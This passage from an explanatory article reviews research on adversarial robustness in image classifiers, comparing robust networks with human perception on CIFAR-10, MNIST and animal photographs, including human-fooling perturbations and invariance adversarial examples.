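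The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. So the robust networks had learned part of how people classify these pictures, but still fell 14 points short. The test was well outside the perturbation budget the networks had trained on, because the images weren't small alterations of photographs.

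### Small changes that fool people as well

Some images that still fool robust networks also fool people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs to change a network's answer. They then showed the photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. Changes computed from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but when the changes came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal.

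The researchers could also influence which animal people saw. When they altered photographs towards a particular animal, such as a dog towards a frog, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. In a follow-up, showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

These changes were larger than those in most robustness tests. Their L<sub>2</sub> size was 30, ten times the budget used to train the network. A change of that size typically shifts each pixel by about 8% of its range, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most 3%. But 30 is still small compared with the L<sub>2</sub> distance of about 130 between two typical photographs, and random changes of the same size don't affect what people see.

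People remained more robust than the networks. Changes to a picture had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted those of a second network trained in the same way. But if a careful viewer also sees a frog in an altered picture, that picture doesn't count as fooling the network.

### How well people do on the benchmark's hardest images

Standard tests of robust accuracy treat the original label of an attacked image as still correct, without checking what people see in it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using CIFAR-10 and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Their best network classified 73.71% of the attacked images correctly, close to today's best score. Three members of the team then looked at the 2,629 images it got wrong.

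On average they named the original object in about 64% of them. If people would also get the other 7,371 images right, their overall score would be

(7,371 + 1,675) ÷ 10,000 = 90.46%

The attack made the images harder for people. The three raters' average accuracy was 25% lower than on the same photographs before the attack.

The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning the original object was no longer properly visible. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters (three people and OpenAI's GPT-4) named the object, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. For instance, one attacked photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

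The 26% error rate overstates the network's real shortfall, but most of the errors are real. Of the 2,629 images it misclassified, 1,902 still showed the original object by the researchers' own rule. Invalid test images account for only the other 28% of the errors.

The human score is a rough estimate. It comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the study, and they didn't look at the images that the network got right. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people. A search aimed at human vision might find changes that make people misclassify many of the other 7,371 photographs, so the true ceiling for a network that sees exactly as people do could be lower than 90%.

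Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar figure in a different way. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance with the training methods of the time would take about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any network they trained, and a better training method could change them.

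*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives further evidence that the original labels aren't always right for attacked images. When attacks within 8/255 fooled the robust system it describes, they "not infrequently" affected human perception in similar ways.

### Networks that miss real changes

A network can also be too robust and keep its old label after a small change has turned one object into another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such pictures *invariance adversarial examples*. In one of them, changing 20 pixels made a handwritten 3 look like a 5 to people, but robust networks still classified it as a 3.

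To make these images, a program took a digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit, and made the first more like the second, within a fixed limit on the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4, where black is 0 and white is 1, the program changed which digit people saw in 37% of cases, and the researcher did so in 88%.

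One test used a network proven to keep its answer on at least 87% of test digits when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. The network gave the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, which would count as excellent robustness on a standard test, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about chance. The proof was correct, but it also covered changes that made people see a different digit.

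Undefended networks did better on these pictures. Among the roughly 20 images from the program that had changed the human label at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained against PGD at that budget never did. The sample is small, but the pattern held at a budget of 0.4 and for other defences. Training against larger changes lowered agreement with people further, and even training budgets below 0.1 reduced it somewhat. Here adversarial training removes errors in which the network changes its answer though the digit is the same, but adds errors in which it keeps its answer after the digit has changed.

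A network can learn this without losing accuracy on the normal test because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits. In that dataset, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8, and small changes barely affect it. But the number of bright pixels doesn't define an 8, and people don't use it to recognise one. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

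A change of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel is about ten times larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the problem should be much rarer on CIFAR-10, though that budget was still enough to produce the 727 invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid images. When that happens, the network learns to answer "horse" for a picture that no longer shows a horse.
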